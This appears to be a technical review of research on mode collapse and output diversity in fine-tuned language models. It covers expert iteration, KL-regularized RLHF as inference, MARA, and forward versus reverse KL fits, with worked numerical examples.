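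Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study the case where some users are malicious, for example because a competitor pays them to pick bad outputs. The expected reward still can't fall as long as the covariance between e^r under the honest users' reward and e^r under the malicious users' reward is positive or zero. That guarantee no longer holds if the covariance is negative.

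Suppose half of the users choose by the true reward and half by its negative, each from a very large number of samples. In one round, the formula raises the probability of C by about 1% and D by about 9%, and lowers A and B by about 3% each. The mean reward falls from 0.70 to 0.69. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence. However, their result for that case is a lower bound that stops being useful, so it allows reward to fall below its starting level but doesn't prove that it will.

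### Diversity over successive rounds

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment with language models in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They ran expert iteration on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. In each round they sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and restarted fine-tuning from the original model.

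Two rounds of expert iteration, starting with samples from a supervised fine-tuned model, raised GSM8K accuracy from 41% to 48% for the smaller model and from 48% to 53% for the larger. Pass@96, the chance that at least one of 96 samples is correct, rose from 72% to 80% for the smaller model and from 84% to 88% for the larger. Part of the smaller model's gain in pass@96 was a recovery from a drop during supervised fine-tuning, since it had reached 76% halfway through that training.

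Havrilla and colleagues measured diversity in runs without supervised data by counting how many solutions differed in their exact text and how many differed in their sequence of calculations. Both counts rose for about two rounds. After that, the variety of calculations levelled off or fell slightly, while the larger model's texts grew more varied until every sample was worded differently.

The early rise is consistent with the exact theory. These models began with accuracies of 3% to 6%, so at first they produced few correct solutions that could differ from one another. Deleting duplicates probably contributed to the rise too. One of the supervised models produced an average of only 3.7 distinct correct solutions in 96 attempts at a training problem, so common solutions must have lost a lot of weight when their duplicates were removed.

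More recent measurements differ on whether diversity rises or falls. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports that a single model's diversity on MATH, a set of competition problems, dropped significantly over repeated rounds of training on its own output, while a group of models trained on separate data kept its diversity. *DIVE* (2025) compared plain self-improvement with a version that pools data from all rounds and selects varied examples. The second version was more diverse in every round on all six measures.

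Restarting from the original model may slow the narrowing. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a model with 150 million parameters shifted towards one dominant answer format more slowly under three rounds of expert iteration than under PPO. The paper suggests restarting as the reason but doesn't test this. Expert iteration also performed consistently worse than PPO.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found that filtering increased the diversity of a model's final answers. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own shortest correct solution to each problem. The number of distinct final answers among 32 samples rose by 0.56, whereas it fell by 1.30 under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Much of this difference comes from accuracy, since the filtered model became slightly less accurate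 and wrong answers can vary. Among correct solutions alone, the GRPO-trained model's wording was still about 15% less varied than the filtered model's, but this doesn't show that filtering made correct solutions more varied than they were before training.

Accuracy usually improves most in the early rounds. Singh and colleagues saw diminishing gains after a couple of rounds and suspected overfitting to a small set of problems. *OptProver* (2026), a theorem-proving system, also made its largest gain in the first round. But Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, saw no sign of saturation over three rounds of training a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal program specifications. Their training set kept growing, which may explain the difference. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts at each of the 300 test problems, the resulting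 model solved 33 that the fine-tuned model could not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

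## Control as inference and the target of regularized training

For RWR and expert iteration, we start from a training procedure and calculate the distribution it produces. In control as inference, we first define the distribution that training should reach, which is the reference model's answers conditioned on success, and then look for a way to reach it. For RLHF with its usual penalty, this target has an exact formula. At the small values of β common in practice, this distribution puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

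### Conditioning on success

The standard account is by Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no event to a decision problem. For a language model, suppose that each answer y either succeeds or fails, with

p(success | y) = exp[(r(y) − r_max) / β]

where r_max is the highest reward. Subtracting r_max keeps the probability from exceeding 1. The best answer always succeeds, and the chance of success shrinks by a factor of e for every β of reward that an answer lacks. Nobody ever observes this event. It is only a device for turning rewards into probabilities, and Levine grants that the exponential may look arbitrary at first.

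Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer, given that it succeeded:

π*(y) = π0(y) p(success | y) / p(success) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), which makes the probabilities sum to one, and r_max has cancelled out.

In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, C always succeeds, A and B succeed 13.5% of the time, and D succeeds 0.03% of the time. The reference model's overall success rate is 0.195. C accounts for 0.100 of that, so its probability given success is 0.100/0.195, or 0.513. The corresponding probabilities for A, B and D are 0.347, 0.139 and 0.0003.

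One could sample from π* without training by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping each with probability p(success | y). In the example, this takes about five draws per accepted answer. On a hard prompt, nearly every draw would be rejected, so training a policy to produce answers like the accepted ones directly takes less compute.

Other definitions of success give the earlier methods. If an answer succeeds when it passes a checker, conditioning on success gives the filtered distribution of expert iteration. If the probability of success equals the reward, conditioning on one success gives one round of plain RWR, and conditioning on n independent successes gives n rounds. With weights of exp(r/β), n exact rounds multiply each reference probability by exp[n r(y)/β], up to normalization. The result is π* with a regularization strength of β/n, so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same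 distribution as fully optimizing the RLHF objective at β = 0.1.

### The usual objective as variational inference

To see why that objective leads to π*, write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and collect the logarithms:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π || π0) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z π*(y), so the whole expression equals

β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence to π*. The best policy is π* itself. At β = 0.1 in the example, the highest possible score, β log Z, is 0.8364. The policy that always answers C scores 0.7697. The shortfall of 0.0667 equals 0.1 × KL(C-only || π*).

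This procedure is a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is too hard to compute or sample from by finding the closest member of a more manageable family. Here the family is every distribution the network can represent. Levine starts from a uniform distribution over actions, so the penalty reduces to an entropy bonus. Korbak and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the pretrained language model and describe fine-tuning in Bayesian terms. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

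They see the main benefit of this description as separating modelling (choosing a target) from inference (approximating it). Either can fail without the other. If a fine-tuned model has lost good answers, either the target lacked them or training missed part of the target, and the remedies are different.

Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning. They argue that maximizing reward without a penalty leads to degenerate text, and that minimizing forward KL to a target, which isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. The first claim has held up less well than the second. Lambert shows what he calls a healthy curve from a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0). The reward from a checker climbs over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the reference model rises and then fluctuates.

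They also note that their account offers little guidance on choosing β and doesn't explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, the mean reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π || π0). A partial explanation is possible. If the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean reward under π* is higher by σ²/β, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). The gain is then σ√(2 KL), which matches the observed pattern. But this compares the target distributions for different values of β, and a training run doesn't necessarily pass through them.

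### Reward gaps and probability ratios

Korbak and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty explains how RLHF preserves the diversity of the original model. GX-Chen and colleagues took the same formula for π* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared two answers at a time, which makes Z cancel:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π0(y₁) / π0(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

Raising an answer's reward by β multiplies its probability relative to another answer by e. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, or more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times. A gap of 0.01 produces a ratio of about 22,000. At this β, two such answers can both keep substantial probability only if their rewards agree to within a few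 thousandths, which is a lot to expect of a reward learned from human comparisons.

If the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes, and the ratio is the same as under the reference model for any β. In a small simulation, one of two equally good answers was 15 times as likely as the other under the reference distribution, and training reproduced that ratio.

When a rarer answer has the higher reward, there is exactly one β at which the two become equally likely:

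β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π0(y₁) − log π0(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on two groups of answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05, the other with a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. According to the formula, the two groups are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and the preferred group did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the four-answer example, A and C are equally likely at β = 0.2/log 5, or about 0.124.

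| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.215 | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.756 | 3.3 |
| 0.124 | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.416 | 0.001 | 0.882 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.347 | 0.139 | 0.513 | 0.0003 | 0.902 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.886 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 |

The last row is a collapsed policy and also the correct solution of the objective at β = 0.01. More computing power, wider exploration or a better optimizer would only bring the model closer to it. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe collapse as the natural result of matching the target correctly. The policy still gives A some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* would predict, but only about one part in 100 million.

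An entropy bonus is a common remedy, and its effect depends on whether the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a bonus with weight η to the penalized objective changes the target to

π0(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp[r(y)/(β+η)]

up to normalization. The bonus weakens the influence of the reward and also flattens the reference model. With β and η both at 0.1, A, B, C and D get 0.347, 0.220, 0.422 and 0.011. The ratio of A to B falls from 2.5 to 1.6, which no choice of β alone could achieve. But D also becomes about 30 times as likely as it was without the bonus, and with small coefficients a reward gap still dominates everything else.

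### Whether equal rewards cause collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues list both a small β and equal rewards as causes of collapse, but these seem to be different problems. When β is small and the rewards differ, training removes good answers that the reference model used to give. When the rewards are equal, the target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. If one correct answer was already 15 times as likely as another, the trained model is narrow because it inherited that imbalance, and training has only failed to add variety.

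*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the ICLR version of the preprint, words some of these claims more carefully. The preprint says that coverage depends primarily on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL penalty. The conference abstract includes the type of penalty among the factors that jointly define the target. The preprint's abstract calls the common targets "unimodal", while the conference abstract says that their mass tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. The conference abstract still says that the objective induces collapse "by construction" whatever the algorithm, which remains too strong a claim when rewards are equal.

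The guarantee for equal rewards also needs a positive β. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to the best answers, keeping their relative probabilities. At exactly zero, every mixture of the best answers is optimal, including a policy that always gives the same one. Korbak's Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* describes a case in which researchers rewarded a language model with 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise, without a KL penalty. Infinitely many texts would have earned the full reward, but the model ended up repeating "Paris" as often as it could.

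### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target lacks variety, one can choose a different target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method named Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for good answers. Among the sampled answers that reach the threshold, it takes the one that is most likely under the reference model as the anchor, z. Every answer y that reaches the threshold then gets a new reward,

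r(z) + β [log π0(z) − log π0(y)]

and answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. The added term compensates exactly for y's lower reference probability, so all the good answers become equally likely in the target.

With a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.1, the anchor in the four-answer example is A. B's reward rises from 0.8 to 0.892, while C's falls from 1.0 to 0.961. The target then gives A, B and C each a probability of almost exactly one third. Under this target, the mean original reward is 0.867, compared with 0.902 under the ordinary target, because MARA does not favor C for its higher reward. With a threshold of 0.9, only C would qualify and MARA would change nothing, so the threshold determines which differences in quality affect the target.

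Another difficulty is that the method equalizes the probabilities of exact texts, not of meanings. A point that people can phrase in a thousand ways would get a thousand times the probability of a point with only one phrasing.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Under ordinary training, across several values of β and random seeds, all runs but one ended up producing a single number. With MARA, many runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often.

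They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model and evaluated it on creative questions with a different reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method. One version of MARA uses the usual penalty, KL(π || π0), and the other uses the reversed one, KL(π0 || π).

| Model | Training reward | Reward on test questions | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
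|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The rewards on the test questions are encouraging, and the version with the reversed penalty gave more functionally distinct answers than RLOO, by about two standard errors. But semantic diversity fell under every method, and MARA did not restore any of it.

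The gains in chemistry were modest too. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a system that trains a language model to write molecules as text, and counted the unique high-scoring molecules found within a fixed budget of evaluations. On two drug-design tasks, the count rose by about 4% at a score threshold of 0.80 (from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task). It rose by 11% to 13% at the stricter threshold of 0.85 (from 1,098 to 1,235 in one case), although the results varied a lot between runs. Broader structural variety stayed about the same or fell slightly.

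### Collapse that the target can't explain

In the experiment with random integers, the two numbers earned equal rewards, so the target kept the base model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but some settled on the less likely number. A target that preserves the original ratio cannot explain those runs, so the path that training takes must also matter.

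In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) propose that collapse under equal rewards can result from the same feedback that raised the ratio of A to B from 2.50 to 2.58 in a single step of REINFORCE. They argue that over many small steps this feedback inevitably leads to collapse.

The mechanism is real, but Sinha and colleagues overstate it in two ways. They describe the ratio as growing exponentially, yet with equal rewards the growth slows as the mean reward approaches the reward of the good answers. They also say that the result holds regardless of KL regularization. But the theorem covers only expected reward, and the KL-penalized objective has a single optimum, at which answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio. The rich-get-richer effect favours the answer that is already ahead, so on its own it can't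 explain the runs that ended on 2.

Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of the answer, estimated from how often it appears in a batch. Training then aims for probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a small grid task with several equally good end points, the error in the learned distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. In the four-answer example, the target would be 0.286, 0.286, 0.357 and 0.071, so the poor answer D would appear about once in 14 tries. If a checker gives wrong answers a reward of 0, their target probability is also 0.

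### Uncertainty and luck

The word "posterior" suggests that π* represents the model's beliefs. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object to this in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* because the formula weights each action by its expected reward, regardless of how uncertain that reward is.

In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and many others give slightly less. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent should try it once, because a bad result loses 3 compared with the safe choice, whereas a good one gains an extra 1 in every later round. But if both possibilities are equally likely, the expected reward is 0, so the inference formula makes the action improbable. With 100 actions and β = 1, the agent would try it about once in 270 rounds. Thompson sampling, an older method, picks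 each action with the probability that it is the best one, so it would try the uncertain action half the time.

O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms based on the inference view work well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. Their fix, K-learning, puts the uncertainty back into the calculation. For fine-tuning, the objection affects how to read π* but not its algebra, which takes the rewards as given. C's probability of 0.513 in the example depends on β, so it doesn't measure anyone's confidence in C. A developer could raise it to nearly 1 by changing β, without learning anything new about the answers.

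Levine describes another problem, which arises when actions have random consequences. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.7, a gamble earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The gamble is worse on average, but at β = 0.1, conditioning on success makes it about ten times as likely as the safe action, because most of the successes come from gambles that paid off. Exact inference in effect assumes that the agent can influence its luck. Levine's solution is to hold the probabilities of the outcomes fixed and let only the policy change. The policy then depends on expected reward, and the safe action becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the gamble.

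Text generation mostly avoids the problem of conditioning on luck, because the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token. Outcomes become random if the model searches the web or talks to a person partway through its answer, or if the same answer can receive different grades. The equivalence with repeated RWR then also fails, because exponential weights favour answers with more variable rewards, even when the average is the same, while the penalized objective depends on rewards only through their average.

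### The value of staying close to the reference model

One commenter on Korbak's forum post raised a different objection, questioning whether π* is desirable at all. The commenter argued that in practice a model should usually give the answer that looks best, with no randomness. If a user wants ten different samples, the reward should account for variety, and staying close to web text is an odd way to get it. On this view, the penalty is a useful hack that keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to remain accurate.

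Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on a goal as complex as telling the truth, so staying close to existing data would keep the model from exploiting bad feedback. The commenter added that conditioning a good predictor is principled if the aim is to predict the world well. Korbak thought the dispute came down to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. Closeness to the original distribution might be only a means to an end for a decision-maker, but it might have value in itself for a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge.

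A third commenter complained that the argument includes no reason to think collapse is bad, and said that collapsing onto the best answer is very different from collapsing onto a bad one. Korbak and colleagues give some reasons in the paper. A full distribution makes it possible to measure a model's uncertainty, and the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that compare many samples can improve on it.

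The ratio formula shows that the penalty preserves the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. Whether that is desirable depends on where those proportions came from. When a user asks for a random 1 or 2, the model's preference for 1 is an accident, and removing it with MARA is right. But suppose that a model gives two possible diagnoses in a ratio of 15 to 1 because that is how often each turns out to be correct, and that raters reward both equally as sensible replies. Making them equally likely would discard information about how often each is correct, which the reward does not contain.

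## Mode-seeking and mass-covering fits to a target

Control as inference defines a target distribution, and training then fits a network to it. Two methods with the same target can produce different policies if one minimizes forward KL to the target and the other minimizes reverse KL. A forward-KL fit tends to be mass-covering, which means it spreads over everything the target contains, even if the policy then gives some bad answers. A reverse-KL fit tends to be mode-seeking, which means it concentrates on some of the target's likely answers and drops others. The best fits differ only when the policy can't match the target exactly. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large language models.

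### One bound and two fits

Neumann (2011), in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, compared the two directions in robot learning. The comparison starts from the probability that the current policy succeeds, where success is the imaginary event from control as inference. For any helper distribution q,

log p(success) = L(q, π) + KL(q || π given success)

L(q, π) = Σ q(y) log [π(y) p(success | y) / q(y)]

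Since a KL divergence is never negative, L is a lower bound on the log-probability of success. In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, the reference model succeeds with probability 0.195, so the log-probability is −1.64. If q is the reference model, the bound is −3.00 and the KL term is 1.36. If q is the reference model conditioned on success, the KL term is 0 and the bound is exact.

Training alternates between two steps. The first chooses q to shrink the KL term, and the second changes the policy to raise L. In RWR, q is the set of sampled answers weighted by reward, with no restriction on its shape. RWR's second step is the forward-KL refit.

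Neumann's variational method restricts q to the same family of distributions as the policy. The first step therefore finds the member of that family with the smallest reverse KL, KL(q || π given success), and the second step sets the policy equal to q. Both methods raise the same bound, but they apply the restriction to the policy's family in different steps.

Neumann illustrates the result with a reward with two separate peaks and a policy that is a single normal distribution. The forward fit covers both peaks and the low-reward region between them, while the reverse fit covers one peak. As a numerical example, suppose the target has equal peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best forward fit is centred on 0, where the target has almost no probability, and has a standard deviation of 2.06. Only 24% of its samples land within 0.5 of a peak, compared with 68% of the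 target's. The best reverse fit is centred on one peak and matches the target's 68%, but almost none of its samples land near the other peak.

In the cannon task, a simulated cannon had to hit a target up to 10 metres away in varying wind by choosing a launch angle and speed. Several combinations hit the same spot. A steep shot and a flat one can both land on the target, while a shot at the same speed and an angle halfway between them flies too far. With the same algorithm, the final policy missed by 0.08 metres on average using the reverse fit and 0.26 metres using the forward fit. A kernel-based relative of RWR learned about as fast as the forward version but found worse solutions.

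The difference was smaller in a second task, where a simulated robot had to keep its balance after pushes of different strengths. The final scores were −51.2 for the reverse fit and −62.1 for the forward fit (higher is better). Neumann notes that a reverse fit could settle on an inferior peak, though this didn't happen in the experiments. The reverse fit also took much more computing because, unlike the forward fit, it has no closed-form solution here.

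These results favour mode-seeking, but a robot needs only one good shot, so dropping the others does it no harm. The trade-off is different for a model that should offer a user several answers or make many different attempts at a proof.

### The same contrast for text

*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes the two directions for models that produce text. Its target gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r measures how close the output is to a known correct one and τ corresponds to β. The target has no reference model, which is equivalent to having a uniform one.

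Maximizing expected reward plus an entropy bonus minimizes reverse KL to this target. Norouzi and colleagues instead sample outputs from the target and train the model to imitate them, which minimizes forward KL. If the model can represent the target, both objectives have the same optimum. The forward version is attractive in practice because the target stays fixed, so training can draw samples from it without running the model. Reward-based training has to keep sampling from the model as it changes, and early on the model may rarely produce a good output.

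The method improved speech recognition and machine translation over ordinary maximum likelihood. But maximum likelihood also minimizes forward KL, with a target that puts all its probability on the correct output (the case τ = 0). The improvement is therefore better evidence for using a softer target than for choosing forward KL over reverse KL.

Sampling from the target was easy because Norouzi and colleagues defined reward by the number of edits separating an output from the correct one. They could pick a number of edits and then make that many to the correct output. No such shortcut exists for a learned reward model or a proof checker, where finding good outputs is the hard part.

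Norouzi and colleagues also show that the gap between forward and reverse KL shrinks as the policy approaches the target. The choice between them therefore matters most when the fit is poor. With a target of 0.5 and 0.5 and a policy of 0.55 and 0.45, forward KL is 0.00503 and reverse KL is 0.00501. With a policy of 0.9 and 0.1, forward KL is 0.51 and reverse KL is 0.37.

### Whether a language model can match its target

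Suppose a prompt asks for a capital city and its country, and the target gives "Paris, France" and "Tokyo, Japan" half the time each. If the policy must choose the country independently of the city, the best forward fit picks each city and each country half the time, so half of its answers are mismatched, such as "Paris, Japan". The best reverse fit always gives the same correct pair. If the country can depend on the city, both fits match the target exactly and both divergences are zero.

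Language models choose each token in light of the earlier ones, so GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering doesn't necessarily carry over to them. In a small simulation, they fitted a two-peaked target first with a normal distribution and then with a policy with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. The normal distribution behaved as Neumann described, but the flexible policy closely approximated both peaks in either direction. On this view, the target is the first thing to examine if a well-trained model lacks variety.

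A language model is less flexible than a table of separate probabilities, though. To match a target, it has to give each token the right probability before the rest of the answer has been generated. Suppose the reference model starts proofs in two ways, equally often, and 30% of the proofs that start the first way are correct, compared with 10% for the second. Then 75% of correct proofs start the first way. To reproduce that figure, the model must in effect encode both success rates, and it needs similar information at every later token. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites proofs that for some models and fairly simple checkers, no model that generates text token by token can match the original distribution of correct answers.

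### The penalty is a separate choice

Some papers that recommend forward KL mean reversing the penalty, which changes the target instead of the way training fits it. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the target for the reversed penalty, KL(π0 || π). It gives each answer the probability

β π0(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The usual penalty multiplies π0(y) by an exponential of the reward instead. In the four-answer example, the two targets compare as follows.

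| β | Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Usual | 0.347 | 0.139 | 0.513 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | Reversed | 0.232 | 0.093 | 0.650 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | Usual | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | Reversed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.963 | 0.0025 |

At β = 0.1, the reversed penalty gives C more probability than the usual penalty does, so the supposedly mass-covering penalty produces the narrower target. At β = 0.01, the reversed penalty produces the broader target. A and B together keep about 3.5% of the probability, compared with roughly one part in 70 million under the usual penalty. When β is small, the reversed penalty reduces the probability of a lower-reward answer roughly in proportion to β, which is a much smaller reduction than the exponential one under the usual penalty. The bad answer D keeps more probability for the same reason. With either penalty, A remains 2.5 times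 as likely as B.

One method can also use both directions. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, start with two penalties of the usual kind, one for distance from the reference model and one for distance from the latest policy, πₜ. These define the target

π0(y)^α πₜ(y)^(1−α) exp[A(y)/β]

up to normalization, where A(y) is the answer's advantage and α sets the balance between the two penalties. Each round then fits the next policy to this target by weighted supervised training, which minimizes forward KL. (The paper calls its two penalties "forward KL", although they have the form KL(π || π0).)

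This modern descendant of RWR also fixes the drift caused by repeated advantage weighting. If every fit is exact and α is above zero, the policy converges over the rounds to the usual RLHF target with regularization strength αβ, instead of becoming more and more concentrated.

### Small β with an imperfect fit

As β shrinks towards zero, the usual target with a right-or-wrong checker approaches the reference model conditioned on passing the check. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model.

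The filtered model can't be the target of a reverse-KL fit. It gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, while any ordinary language model gives them some probability, so the reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL doesn't have this problem. In their work on distribution matching, Khalifa, Korbak, Dymetman and others first define a target like this one and then choose the divergence separately.

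Dymetman argues that when a policy can't match the target, a small β pushes it towards a few valid answers. With a right-or-wrong checker, the expected reward in the usual objective is the share of valid answers. At small β, a slightly higher share outweighs a large departure from the reference model. A language model can easily memorize one valid answer and repeat it, but reproducing the whole filtered model is hard.

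An example with five possible answers shows how the objective ranks such policies. The reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. The filtered model therefore gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. Dymetman compares four policies without training any of them. One is the filtered model, and another always gives the first answer. A third is close to the filtered model but gives invalid answers 7% of the time. The last gives the third answer 88% of the time and invalid answers 2% of the time.

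| Policy | Valid share | KL(π \|\| π0) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| Nearly the filtered model | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly the third answer | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The filtered model has the highest score in both columns, but if the policy can't reach it, the ranking of the others depends on β. At β = 0.1, the policy that nearly matches the filtered model comes next. When β is below about 0.064, the policy that mostly gives the third answer overtakes it, and below about 0.038, the policy that always gives the first answer does too. Yet the nearly matching policy would have to move only 7% of its probability to become the filtered model, compared with 54% for the policy that mostly gives the third answer.

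Dymetman then optimized a tiny model. Its answers are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is valid if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The policy's last token can depend only on the middle one, so the policy can't represent the filtered model.

At β = 0.2, the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The best forward fit was much closer to the filtered model, with a forward KL of about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy at the smallest β. But only 39% of the forward fit's answers were valid, hardly more than before training. Dymetman presents the collapse as a failure of the usual objective, which it is if the aim is to reproduce the filtered model, but a user who needs valid answers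 would still choose the collapsed policy.

The imperfect fit explains only part of this collapse. To be always valid, a policy of this kind has to pair each middle token with a single last token, and therefore with a single first token. It can then use at most three of the nine valid sequences, but it doesn't have to use only one. A policy that picks a first token and copies it twice is always valid. It can also stay closer to the reference model than a policy that always answers 000, so it can achieve a higher score at every β. The rest of the collapse, from three sequences to one, must come from the optimization.

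Dymetman found a similar problem in a model flexible enough to represent the filtered model. It still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference model, because the early push towards validity concentrated it on a single answer. Starting from a solution for a larger β reduced the collapse substantially. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a flexible policy has the target as its optimum in either direction, but training doesn't always reach it. Dymetman describes the argument about imperfect fits as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee for real language models.

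### Changing the divergence to the target

The cleanest test of KL direction keeps the target fixed and changes only the divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Dymetman is a co-author, so the experiment isn't independent of his theory. The paper uses the filtered model as the target and fits the policy to it with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

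In practice, the method gives each sampled proof a reward of

[p(y) / π(y)]^(1−α) − 1

where p(y) is the proof's probability under the filtered model, and it caps very large values. An incorrect proof has p(y) = 0 and always gets −1. Suppose a correct proof is four times as likely under the filtered model as under the policy. At α = 0 it gets a reward of 3, and at α = 0.5 it gets 1. At α = 0.999 it gets about 0.001, nearly the same as any other correct proof. A low α therefore gives extra reward to correct proofs that the policy has neglected, while a high α behaves like an ordinary right-or-wrong checker.

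Calculating p(y) requires an estimate of how often the reference model solves the problem. The method makes this estimate from the four proofs it already samples in each step. Using 128 samples from the reference model instead gave no clear advantage.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested it with 256 attempts at each of 200 others.

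| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, usual penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.999 (close to reverse KL) | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Going from α = 0.25 to α = 0.999 raises pass@1 by almost 10 points and lowers pass@256 by 7. The target is the same throughout, so it can't be the cause of the difference. The proofs also became less varied. The entropy of the lemmas and earlier theorems they used was 4.1 before training, 3.9 at α = 0.25 and 2.5 at α = 0.999. For one problem, GRPO without a penalty produced 16 identical proofs.

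The advantage over simpler remedies is small. Each problem counts for half a point of pass@256, so α = 0.25 solved 15 more problems than GRPO without a penalty but only 3 more than GRPO with β = 0.1. A version of GRPO that gives extra reward to correct proofs that are less likely reached 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as α = 0.9. A developer can therefore keep most of the coverage without a forward-KL method.

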